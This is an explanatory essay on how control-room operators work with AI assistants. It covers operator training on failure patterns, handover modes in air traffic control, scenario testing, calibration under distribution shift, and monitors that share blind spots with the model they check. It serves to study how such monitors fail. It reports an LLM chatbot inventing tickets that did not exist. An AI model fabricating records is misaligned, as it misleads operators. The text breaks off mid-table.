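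For a grid assistant, one case might be a storm in which the recommended switching overloaded a neighbouring line, and the lesson might be "check neighbouring lines when two lines are out". Mozannar and colleagues tried the method on crowd workers answering questions about text passages. About half of the workers who received the training correctly identified where the AI failed, and their results improved. The other half did not learn this, so a control room would need to test its operators after training.

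A later attempt to teach failure patterns improved people's work with an image classifier but not with a language model. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why. They judge whether a pattern is worth teaching by its coverage, the share of all errors that it accounts for, and its error ratio, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones. Here are both measures for the invented grid assistant:

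| Scenario | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 12 | 588 | 16% | 0.02 |
| One line out of service | 15 | 235 | 19% | 0.06 |
| Storm, two lines out | 30 | 70 | 39% | 0.43 |
| Missing measurements | 20 | 30 | 26% | 0.67 |

Stringham and colleagues use a minimum error ratio of 0.5, which means at least one wrong answer in three, but recommend setting the threshold to suit the application. At 0.5, the company would teach operators about missing measurements but not about storms, the largest source of errors, so a control room would need a lower threshold.

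They found that teachable patterns did exist. On a set of school mathematics problems, five types of problem met the threshold for GPT-3.5 and accounted for 38 percent of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, only one type did, and it accounted for 11 percent of errors. A short lesson about GPT-4o would therefore leave most of its errors unexplained. Automatic methods for finding such patterns gave mixed results, which may be why the earlier teaching failed.

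The benefit of teaching also depended on what was measured. In a user study by Stringham and colleagues, teaching helped people predict when the model would fail but didn't improve the accuracy of the answers they reached with the model. Someone may know that an answer is unreliable without being able to produce a better one. For example, a grid operator who learns to distrust the model's advice during storms still has to work out how to run the grid.

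### Constraints, alternatives and "what if"

Training about failures helps people judge a system's reliability. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes this remedy for over-reliance from a second kind, which gets people to weigh the evidence in the case themselves. Three design tools for control rooms serve that second purpose.

The first is a display of the constraints on a decision, an approach known as ecological interface design. It shows what physical laws and operating rules allow, no matter who chooses the action. For a grid, it might show each line's load and limit, and the range of battery output that keeps every line within its limit. In the heatwave example, an operator who knew how hot it was outside could see the assistant's line limit on the screen and notice that it was too high.

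Experiments with air traffic controllers give this idea only partial support. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) reports on MAHALO, a project that tested advice on keeping aircraft apart with 36 controllers in two countries. The advice came with a simple line on the display, a diagram of the constraints, or the diagram plus text. The controllers liked the diagrams and could use them to adjust the advice or work out their own solution. But the type of display had no overall effect on how they responded to the advice. They responded more favourably when the advice matched their own preferred distance between aircraft.

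If a diagram led controllers to accept more good advice and less bad advice, their overall acceptance might not change, so an average can hide an improvement. The preference for familiar advice is more worrying, because operators could accept advice that repeats their own mistakes from an assistant trained to imitate them. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend checking personalised systems against performance targets. They also note that controllers short of time may want a workable answer without an explanation.

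A second method is to offer several solutions. GridOptions gives operators evidence for and against each of its options, so they compare plans instead of accepting or rejecting one. This can expose weaknesses that a single recommendation would hide. If every plan depends on the same substation, the operator can see that a problem there would leave no workable plan.

Before accepting a busbar change, the operator could run a "what if" simulation of the loss of another line or a drop in wind power to see whether the change would still work. Over time, these simulations would also show which events tend to make the assistant's plans fail. They can't reveal a mistake that the simulator shares with the assistant, so operators also need to compare them with what later happened on the real grid.

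### Handing tasks over

Operators also need to know which tasks the assistant is handling at any moment. CODA, a European research project, has designed explicit rules for this in air traffic control. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, describe three modes:

| Mode | What the assistant does | What the controller does |
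|---|---|---|
| Manual | Monitors and informs | Keeps every task |
| Proactive-Light | Proposes to take over a task | Approves or refuses |
| Proactive-Strong | Takes over a task and notifies the controller | Can veto the change or take the task back |

The controller always keeps responsibility for emergencies, conflict detection and aircraft separation. Whether the assistant may help with other tasks depends on their purpose. It may help with a speed change that smooths traffic flow, but not with one that keeps two aircraft apart. The screen shows whether the controller or the assistant has each task, and every change of mode comes with a notice.

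CODA chooses the mode from the traffic, the number of pending tasks and an estimate of the controller's mental state, each rated low, medium or high for now and for the near future. That makes 3<sup>6</sup> = 729 combinations, too many for anyone to remember, so the designers also summarise them in a small decision tree, which serves much the same purpose as a simple error boundary. Different thresholds for moving up and down, and a minimum time before each change, stop the mode from switching back and forth rapidly. If the estimate of the controller's mental state is missing or unreliable, the assistant can't enter Proactive-Strong.

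The designers refined the design in workshops with controllers. The first version gave controllers five seconds to veto a takeover. Controllers in the final workshop found this much too short and suggested 10 or 15 seconds. They also wanted to be able to take a task back until the assistant had started on it. The time limit matters because silence counts as consent in this mode, so a controller who misses the notice has in effect approved the takeover. Only two expert controllers attended that workshop, and Veyrié and colleagues present the results as design requirements and make no claim about performance.

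CODA's rules make clear who has authority, but not what the assistant can do well. SESAR 3 JU's *Operational services and environment description (OSED)* (2024), the project's concept document, assumes that reliable digital assistants will be available. The modes depend mainly on the controller's workload. In a grid control room, this approach could give the assistant more work during a storm, when operators are busiest and its advice is worst. CODA limits this danger by delegating only routine tasks. A grid company that wanted to delegate more would have to base the mode on the assistant's success rate in the current scenario as well as on workload.

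### When the knowledge goes out of date

What operators learn in training may not last. Mozannar and colleagues cite a study in which telling people a model's accuracy affected their trust, but the effect faded quickly once they saw the model at work. Relying on what they see is sensible if it is representative, but a calm month isn't. In a month with at most one line out and all measurements present, the invented assistant, giving ten recommendations a day, would get about 290 of about 300 right. An operator would have good reason to trust it, but none of that experience would apply to a storm that takes out two lines.

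Operators could repeat the failure cases in a simulator, ideally just before the storm season. Mozannar and colleagues favour teaching with examples that resemble real use over stating an accuracy figure. But they tested people straight after the teaching, so their results don't show how often a grid company should repeat it.

Updates can also make an operator's correct knowledge of an AI's limits out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes an experiment in which people learned an AI's error boundary and then received a more accurate version. Teams did better if the new version introduced no errors where the old one had been right, and worse if it did, despite the improvement in the AI's accuracy.

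Suppose an update raises the invented assistant's score from 923 to 940 out of 1,000, but the assistant now gets 40 situations wrong that it used to handle correctly. Before the update, an operator who knew exactly which situations the assistant handled correctly would have got about 973 right. If the operator keeps accepting and rejecting advice in the same situations, the team's score drops to about 933, because the operator accepts the 40 new errors and rejects the advice that has improved.

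Before releasing an updated model, developers can measure its compatibility, the share of previously correct cases that stay correct. Here that is 883 out of 923, or 96 percent. Developers can also retrain the model with an extra penalty for new errors, though this lowers accuracy somewhat, and tell operators in which situations the model's behavior has changed.

The same problem limits two-way learning. An assistant that adapts to every correction could shift its error boundary each week, while operators are still learning it. The developer could instead collect the corrections, build them into occasional versions and test each version for compatibility, which would slow the assistant's learning to a pace operators can follow.

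### Keeping the operator's own skill

The most serious objection is that operators may lose the ability to manage without the assistant. Today's grid operators know their area in depth because they solve its problems themselves. Marot and colleagues fear that persuasive recommendations would gradually erode this expertise. Automation takes over the easier cases and leaves operators with the hardest ones, so they need more skill than before but get less practice.

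The decline could go unnoticed while the assistant was working. Suppose operators accept all its good advice in two-line storms and spot half of the bad advice. If their success rate without the assistant fell from 65 to 55 percent, the team's would drop only from about 80 to 78 percent. If the assistant then failed altogether, the full ten-point loss would appear at once.

The loss could also compound. If the operators' success rate with missing measurements also fell from 65 to 55 percent, it would be lower than the assistant's 60 percent. The operators would then do better to follow the assistant's advice, and would get even less practice.

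Marot and colleagues reply that operators should keep solving problems by hand and train regularly. Mussi and colleagues want the operator to act as a "director" who gives instructions to one or more AI agents, because people who only supervise soon lose concentration. Controllers in the CODA workshops recommended using the assistant in moderation to preserve their skills.

On quiet days, operators could work out their own answer before seeing the assistant's. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend giving the advice before the operator has decided. That is probably better under time pressure, so a control room could use both orders.

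These replies are plausible, but none comes with measurements of skill over time. A grid company could take such measurements by having its operators work through comparable sets of simulated storms without the assistant every six months. A fall from 65 to 55 percent of cases solved would be hard to detect in one operator, but it would be detectable across a control room's staff if together they attempted a few hundred cases.

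## Can the scenarios be listed and tested in full?

Declared boundaries and capability profiles both begin with a list of scenarios. If the list omits the situation that later causes a blackout, the boundary won't exclude it and the profile won't have a row for it. Critics think such situations are usually missing from the list, because engineers prepare for the dangers they have thought of. Defenders answer that a list has to cover only what can do serious harm, and that engineers have learned most of that from decades of operation.

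The dispute mixes two difficulties. Engineers may know every relevant condition but have too many combinations to test, or they may test every combination of the conditions they listed and still have missed one. Faster computers let them test more combinations but can't add a condition missing from the list.

### Counting the combinations

Suppose a grid company describes its operation by ten conditions, such as demand, wind, temperature and the number of lines out, and divides each into five bands. There are 5<sup>10</sup> = 9,765,625 combinations. At one second per test, trying each combination once would take one computer 113 days. An eleventh condition would raise that to about a year and a half.

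Even a few types of disturbance can produce a very large number of scenarios. *Learning-Enhanced Reduce-Repair-Refine-Optimize Framework for Real-Time Train Platforming* (2026) tests software that reassigns trains to platforms, using only switch failures and platform closures. Each disruption has a location, a starting time and one of 22 durations, from 15 to 120 minutes in five-minute steps. If disruptions can start in any five-minute interval of the day, a hypothetical station with 40 switches and ten platforms has 50 × 288 × 22 = 316,800 possible disruptions and about 50 billion pairs of them. By comparison, *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) evaluates a grid assistant built on GPT-4o on 39 failure scenarios across three small test grids.

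A large number of scenarios no longer rules out a full test by itself. SMC España's *La transición hacia las energías limpias en Europa podría aumentar el riesgo* (2026) reports on a study of European blackout risk that examined billions of possible triggering events in simulation. When the test includes an assistant, the computing time depends on how the assistant works. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2025) reports that, on a test grid with 14 substations, a plain neural network took 0.6 milliseconds per decision and an expert program that searches by simulation took 4.7 seconds. For ten million combinations, the decisions alone would take the network about an hour and a half and the expert program 17 months.

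Testing each combination once may also show little, because each band contains many different situations. *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024) describes a simpler search program that completed 99.7 percent of simulated days on an intact grid and over 96 percent when one line on the high-voltage side was out. For most lines on the low-voltage side, however, losing just that line made the program fail on almost every day. A profile with one row for "one line out of service" would average these results into a figure that describes neither side of the grid.

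### How many tests a rare failure needs

Suppose an assistant passes all of 100 storm tests. If its true failure rate were 3 percent, the chance of passing them all would be 0.97<sup>100</sup>, or just under 5 percent. The tests therefore show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the rate is below 3 percent. This is the "rule of three": after *n* independent tests without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3/*n*.

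| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free tests needed | Time at 100 storm cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 | 100 | 1 year |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3,000 years |

A single failure along the way raises the last requirement from 300,000 tests to about 474,000.

The amount of testing needed depends on the kind of failure. A few hundred cases are enough to check whether the advice is right 90 percent of the time in storms. A limit of 1 failure in 100,000 recommendations makes sense only for failures that an operator can't repair, such as accepted advice that blacks out a region. At ten recommendations a day, that rate means one such failure in 27 years. No company can wait that long for evidence from service, so the evidence has to come from simulation.

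### Why simulated tests count for less

The rule of three assumes independent tests, and simulated tests rarely are. A developer with records of 100 real storms can produce 300,000 tests by varying each storm 3,000 times, but the variants share the same wind pattern and the same damaged lines. A standard approximation gives the number of independent tests that such a set is worth:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

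Here *m* is the number of variants per storm and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With *ρ* = 0.1, the 300,000 tests are equivalent to about 1,000 independent tests, and passing them all shows only that the failure rate is below 0.3 percent. If all variants of a storm pass or fail together, the tests are equivalent to 100 independent tests and the limit is back at 3 percent.

An inaccurate simulator causes a different error that more simulated tests cannot reduce. Suppose the simulator leaves out something that occurs in 1 in 1,000 real situations, such as the effect of a heatwave on line limits, and the assistant fails in half of those situations. The real failure rate is then at least 1 in 2,000, which is 50 times the target of 1 in 100,000.

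Experts can also misjudge which simplifications matter. Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* that mixed train speeds made the task in a train simulator easier, although the simulator's competition documents had presented them as an added difficulty. Slower trains spread the traffic over a longer period, so at most about 46 of 80 trains were active at once, compared with about 64 when all ran at the same speed. Two earlier methods, designed for mixed speeds, did substantially worse at the uniform speed.

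### A sepsis warning outside its developer's tests

Decision support can have problems outside its developer's tests, as hospitals have seen. In 2018 the software company Epic Systems released a model that warns clinicians of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic based the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems, so its problems didn't come from a shortage of cases.

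Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an AUC of 0.63 for 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18 percent of all stays.

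Much of the gap came from what Epic counted as a successful prediction. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model had partly learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after treatment had begun. A grid developer would make a mistake similar to Epic's by testing an assistant on overloads that operators had already noticed.

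Later studies confirm and qualify the warning. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 11 sites and found an overall AUC of 0.65. Across nine hospitals in a single study, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so the same software was nearly useless at one hospital and moderately useful at another. But Epic's model for predicting patient deterioration had an AUC of 0.79 elsewhere, almost the same as the 0.80 in Epic's own tests.

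A second version of the sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients, has done better. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) measured AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 in four health systems, compared with Epic's 0.83 to 0.86. But the settings still didn't transfer between health systems. To catch 60 percent of cases, one needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37.

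The result also depends on what counts as one test. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the second version without local adjustment on 31,951 hospital stays. When they judged it by each patient's highest score, its AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one, when they judged it hour by hour, as clinicians experience it.

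The sepsis case gives critics more reason to distrust developers' own tests than to distrust testing itself, because outside tests found the weakness and the next version was better. But the Michigan team had 2,552 sepsis cases from less than a year, while a grid company may have no blackouts to study from the past twenty years.

### Grid and rail agents in unfamiliar conditions

De Jong and colleagues tested neural networks on line outages that were absent from their training. They trained the networks to imitate expert programs on the intact grid and with any one of six lines out, then tested them with one of two other lines out. The networks included a plain neural network and a graph neural network, which also takes in how the parts of the grid connect.

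| Network | Agreement with expert, familiar conditions | Agreement with expert, new outages | Days completed, familiar outages | Days completed, new outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.6% | 34.7% | 86.3% | 83.7% |
| Graph | 78.5% | 65.1% | 87.8% | 88.0% |
| Graph, trained on the new outages | – | 80.7% | – | 92.7% |

The plain network's agreement with the expert fell by more than half, yet it failed on only a few more days. De Jong and colleagues suggest that this is because several actions often work, and because a few hard days produce many of the unusual decisions. The new outages were also milder than the familiar ones. A program that did nothing completed 54 percent of days with the new outages and 47 percent with the familiar ones.

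These results suggest that an assistant can still work in scenarios missing from its list, though it fails more often than if they had been included. When an expert program took over from the graph network during overloads, the pair failed on 4.6 percent of days with the new outages, about three times the 1.5 percent when the network had trained on those outages.

Other results are mixed. The agent in *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) kept a simulated grid running about equally well through sets of two and three outages, while the grid without an agent did worse as outages increased. Marot and colleagues found that agents in the 2020 grid competition had trouble when renewables supplied 32 percent of the energy, just above the training range of 10 to 30 percent. The agents also failed some runs at 27 percent, so leaving the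 training range can't fully explain the failures.

Castagna and colleagues trained a railway dispatching program on up to 50 trains and tested it on 80. Only about half the trains arrived, though the map was also far more crowded and the rival methods did worse. At most 5 percent of the trains ended up blocking one another, because the program held many back instead of sending them into the congestion. Passengers would still be stranded, but dispatchers can recover from that more easily than from a jammed network.

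### Cascades and surprises

All of these tests extend conditions the developers had already thought of, such as by adding another outage or more trains. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI systems can handle variation that statistics can represent, but that a small fault in tightly connected infrastructure can spread between networks and cause a crisis outside any model's assumptions. They also argue that better technology won't remove such surprises, so people should set the goals and limits in a crisis and AI should work within them.

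They offer no experiment and admit that stress and overload also impair human judgement. They would let machines act alone to stop some electrical cascades, because people react too slowly. Their argument is therefore strongest for decisions that leave people time to think.

An event can be the first of its kind and still consist of conditions that engineers know. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's grid operators, calls the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 the most severe on the European power system in over 20 years and the first ever caused by overvoltage. Developers who tested an assistant only on overloaded lines would have missed this cause. But excessive voltage was a familiar problem. The worked example for the GPT-4o grid assistant is a line outage that pushes the voltage too high at two points. Engineers could have listed overvoltage without foreseeing that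 it would black out two countries, and a simulator that modelled voltage might have shown how that could happen.

### Assistants built on general language models

A program that recommends busbar changes receives a fixed set of measurements, so its developer can at least define the space of possible inputs. This is harder for an assistant built on a general language model, because an operator can type anything into it. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) describes a method for finding critical scenarios in aviation, but the method excludes generative AI.

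Nakamura and Eguchi (2026), in *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?*, report a field trial of such an assistant. For two weeks in 2025, 105 engineers used a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 while they set up and ran a computer network of about 700 devices for a trade exhibition in Tokyo. The chatbot could search design documents, read tickets (records of tasks and faults) and send commands to devices. Nobody gave the engineers a list of permitted tasks. The researchers worked out the categories afterwards, from the conversations:

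| Use | Rated answers | Rated positive |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the network's status | 61 | 77.0% |
| Explaining technology | 84 | 70.2% |
| Analysing configurations | 161 | 68.9% |
| Troubleshooting | 46 | 58.7% |
| Managing the project | 32 | 50.0% |
| Other | 5 | 100% |
| All | 389 | 68.1% |

This is a capability profile drawn up from use. It has the familiar weakness of small samples in each row. With only 46 ratings, the true figure for troubleshooting could be anywhere from about 44 to 73 percent. The engineers also rated only a tenth of the answers, and they judged helpfulness rather than correctness. GPT-4.1 is an old model by now, so the percentages are a poor guide to current assistants, but listing the tasks beforehand would be difficult with any model.

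Of 1,427 commands, 14.9 percent contained syntax errors, which were easy to notice because the devices rejected the commands. Other failures were harder to notice, as when an engineer asked for the tickets assigned to one organisation and the chatbot listed tickets that didn't exist.

Developers of such assistants can list the actions the software may take more easily than the requests people may make. Nakamura and Eguchi switched off the chatbot's ability to change device settings, which ruled out a class of accidents whatever anyone typed. A grid company could run every switching proposal through a power-flow simulation, however the operator had worded the request. Neither measure would have caught the invented tickets. To catch those, the software would have to compare each answer with the ticket database.

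### Making the list manageable

Combination testing covers every small combination of conditions, such as every pair, rather than every full scenario. Ten conditions with five bands each give 45 pairs of conditions and 1,125 pairs of bands. One test covers 45 of the band pairs, and a few dozen well-chosen tests cover them all. Covering every triple takes a few hundred. This works if failures come from two or three conditions acting together. If a failure needs four particular bands at once, 40 tests have about a 6 percent chance of hitting it. The Iberian blackout had several contributing factors, so testing every pair might not have been enough to find it.

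Developers can also organize scenarios around possible harms. Stroeve and colleagues first collect disturbances from hazard lists, safety studies and brainstorming, including ordinary ones such as sensor errors and slow reactions. They then build scenarios around a bad outcome, such as two aircraft converging on one route, and attach the disturbances that could contribute to it. There are far fewer bad outcomes than ways to reach them, so the list stays readable, though it still depends on what the people compiling it can imagine.

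A search program, such as the trained perturbation agent of Tjhay and colleagues, can find some of the scenarios that people would otherwise have to think of themselves. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) has language models look for the most damaging double outages on a 39-bus grid, with a limited number of simulations to check their guesses. That grid has 46 lines and transformers, which form only 1,035 pairs, so an ordinary program can check every pair and score the models' answers against the full results. A good search is much more valuable on a grid with 3,000 lines, which has about 4.5 million pairs and 4.5 billion triples.

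A search that finds no failures doesn't give a failure rate, because the rule of three applies only when tests sample situations in proportion to how often they occur in operation. Testers can correct for this by weighting the results. If the search picks icy two-line storms 50 times as often as they occur, each failure in such a storm counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. This correction requires knowing how often such storms occur, and it can't account for situations the search never picks.

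Narrowing the domain from ten conditions to six reduces the number of combinations from 9.8 million to 15,625. But, as discussed earlier for declared boundaries, operators then lose good advice when they may need it most. The dropped conditions can also still vary, so the company has to keep them fixed or withhold advice when they change.

A company can instead start with a narrow domain and extend it with experience. On calm days, ten recommendations a day for a year without a serious failure would be enough to put the failure rate below about 1 in 1,200. Evidence from storms builds up much more slowly, as the table of waiting times shows. Ten companies could pool their storm records and cut the wait from 30 years to three, but AUCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across the nine hospitals, so one site's record may not hold at another. A safer way to collect evidence is to run the system silently.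 Tuttle and colleagues studied the sepsis model while it produced scores that no clinician saw. A grid assistant could run this way through years of storms before operators saw its advice.

### What would settle the matter

The completeness of a list is partly measurable. Suppose a control room logs 1,000 difficult situations, sorts them by type and finds 20 types that occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical formula, then gives a 20/1,000, or 2 percent, chance that the next difficult situation will be of a new type. With 50 difficult situations a year, operators would meet a new type about once a year. The estimate assumes that the future resembles the period in the log, which may not hold for a grid that is quickly adding wind and solar power.

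A stronger test would be to fix the list in advance and run the assistant silently for several years. Independent reviewers would sort its failures into tested scenarios, untested combinations of listed conditions, and conditions missing from the list. If none of 60 failures involved a missing condition, the rule of three would put the share of such failures below 5 percent, and critics could object only on the basis of rare catastrophes. If 20 of the 60 did, no amount of testing within the list could justify relying on it. The reviewers would also have to record the harm each failure could have done, since one blackout caused by an unlisted condition could do more harm than all the other failures combined.

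Air traffic control can't supply such a record yet because, as Stroeve and colleagues note, its AI systems are still in research and development. GridOptions is already in use and could supply one. But as of 2025 it covered only eight substations of the Dutch grid and worked a day ahead, so it would have met few of the fast-moving situations the critics worry about.

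## Is the system's confidence reliable in unfamiliar situations?

If the list of scenarios has gaps, an assistant will eventually advise on a situation that nobody tested, and its confidence figure may be the operator's only warning. Supporters of self-reporting see this as its main advantage, because the assistant can give a figure even for situations that aren't on the list. Critics reply that a developer can claim "90 percent" means right nine times out of ten only if the assistant was right that often on similar past cases. An unfamiliar situation may have no such cases, which leaves little evidence for the figure when operators most need it.

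A system's confidence can stay high on an unfamiliar input, an alarm can go off over a harmless change, and a monitor can fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors. Making an alarm more sensitive helps with the first problem but worsens the second, and may not help with the third.

### Confidence that stays high

Some models become more confident as conditions become less familiar. Suppose an assistant chooses between two actions, and the gap between their scores grows in proportion to how far wind power is above its average. If the gap is 2 when wind power is 20 percent above average, the assistant's confidence is 88 percent. At 40 percent above average, the gap is 4 and the confidence is 98 percent, even if the training data included nothing beyond 20 percent. Many common neural networks extrapolate in a roughly straight line like this.

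In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made an early large comparison of confidence methods on changed data. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, each at five strengths, and replaced some categories in online advertising records with random ones. The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, for three of the methods.

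| Method | Photographs, median gap | Photographs, gap exceeded in a quarter of cases | Advertising, median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.7 | 28.8 | 9.7 |
| Temperature scaling on old data | 4.9 | 18.0 | 11.3 |
| Several networks combined | 3.7 | 11.0 | 10.0 |

Every method got worse as the data changed more. Combining networks worked best on photographs. But on the advertising records, which are closer to operational data, neither combining networks nor temperature scaling reduced the median gap, and temperature scaling slightly increased it.

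Those networks are small by current standards, but work on power grids reports similar problems. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) says it is well known that the calibration of demand forecasts deteriorates severely in extreme weather. Forecasting models pretrained on large collections of time series may do better. *Are Time Series Foundation Models Well-Calibrated?* (2025) found no systematic over- or underconfidence in their short-term forecasts, but left the effect of changed conditions to future work. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) says their calibration is still only partially understood.

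A detector's usefulness depends on what has changed. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) distinguishes covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their relationship to the outcome stays the same, from concept shift, in which the relationship changes. A new sensor or season can cause covariate shift. The heatwave is a concept shift if temperature isn't among the assistant's inputs, and a monitor that checks only those inputs can't detect it.

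### Detecting disturbances in a control task

Out-of-distribution detection is easier when the inputs do change. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a program that lands a simulated spacecraft, a control task in which each action affects the next input. The tests introduced nine disturbances, and the table shows seven of them, each with the detector that best separated disturbed steps from normal ones.

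| Disturbance | AUC | False alarms when catching 95% of disturbed steps | Average delay before an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 steps |
| Broken correlation between readings | 0.999 | 0% | 0 steps |
| Stuck actuator | 0.919 | 51% | 45 steps |
| Scaled response of the craft | 0.927 | 17% | 297 steps |
| Gradual drift | 0.869 | 49% | 326 steps |
| Delayed readings | 0.697 | 85% | 323 steps |
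| Response altered according to the action | 0.636 | 88% | 334 steps |

The delays depend on a separately set threshold, which was very strict for the detector in the last four rows. An episode without an alarm counts as 334 steps, the time left after the disturbance began, so the delays in those rows mean that the detector usually raised its alarm very late or never. A different detector flagged the scaled response after only 27 steps and separated the cases almost as well.

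Disturbances that make individual readings look wrong are easy to detect. It is harder to detect a change in how actions affect the readings, such as a power station responding to an instruction more weakly than expected, because each reading still looks plausible. The table also overstates how well the detectors would perform in practice, because it reports the best detector for each disturbance, selected after the results were known. A grid company has to choose a detector beforehand, and the best single detector had an average false-alarm rate of 38 percent.

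On a different set of control tasks, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 12.8 percent for a new detector, compared with 22.1 percent for one that uses time-series features. This is clear progress, but at one check every five minutes, 12.8 percent would mean about 37 false alarms a day. The 2021 grid competition allowed 1.5 alarms a day. Many of the 37 would probably be consecutive, and an operator could treat each run of them as one alarm, but even a few runs a day would exceed the competition's limit.

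### Alarms over harmless changes

Even a perfect novelty detector would be a poor detector of errors. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, 2022) simulated one using the known labels of 27 image datasets, with two networks for each. For pictures of new kinds of object, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar pictures. For distorted pictures, it missed more errors and rejected many correct answers. Guérin and colleagues therefore want developers to judge a monitor by the errors it catches, whether or not the input is unfamiliar.

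Monitors that compare whole batches of data can also raise false alarms by chance. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five common detectors on census records for 30 simulated days in which nothing changed. With 50 records a day, the population stability index, a popular measure, raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 records a day, it did so on 1.6 days on average. Another detector almost never gave a false alarm, but it missed nearly all the real changes. A control room that gets ten recommendations a day would need 20 days to collect 200, which is too slow to detect a problem during a storm.

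A better monitor would respond only to changes that make the model worse. Input changes are a weak guide to this, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out, and the correct answers that would reveal a decline often arrive late. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor for models that classify tabular data, meant to detect a decline without correct answers for the new data. It briefly retrains the model's last stage to contradict the model's own answers on a new batch while staying correct on a small set of familiar cases with known answers. The two aims conflict when the batch is familiar data. If the model can do both easily, it had little basis for its answers on the new batch, and the monitor raises an alarm.

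Across 14 datasets, this monitor matched or outperformed 15 others on harmful changes and offered the best trade-off on harmless ones. A mathematical guarantee limits its false alarms if the developer fixes the settings in advance. Its guarantee of detection covers only extreme changes, and the conditions for that guarantee did not hold on any of the ten benchmarks where they were checked. The method evaluates a whole batch at once, so it can signal that the assistant is performing poorly this week but can't identify which recommendation is bad.

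### Monitors with the same blind spots

A second model can check each recommendation separately, but this helps only if it makes different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

both wrong = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ*√[*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)]

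Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If an assistant and its monitor each accept 10 percent of bad switching plans and their errors are independent, 1 percent of bad plans get past both. That share rises to 4.2 percent if the correlation is 0.36.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 language models on five datasets, using signals from inside the models, and measured the correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family. Between families the correlation was 0.26, which would lower the 4.2 percent to 3.3. Halving the monitor's own error rate to 5 percent would lower it more, to 2.9. In their data, switching families reduced shared errors only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent of false claims, and with another way of reading the signals it didn't reduce them at all. In the worst case, 37 percent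 of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

Developers can run another check without knowing the right answers. A developer asks two models whether line A will carry more current than line B, and separately whether it will carry less. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. But two models that consistently give the same wrong answer will pass this check.

Agreement among models can be misleading. Kaddour and colleagues asked GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 to predict the outcome of 100 long programming tasks. Before the work began, all three models agreed on 87 percent of the predictions, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were correct. When the researchers told the models to look for bugs in the finished work, they agreed on 44 percent, and 38 percent of those shared predictions were correct. The instructions and information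 given to a monitor may therefore matter more than the choice of model. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language models that judge other models' output.

### How well language models know their limits

The newest measurements show large differences between models and between tasks.

| Model | Date of study | Task | Average stated confidence | Actual success |
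|---|---|---|---|---|
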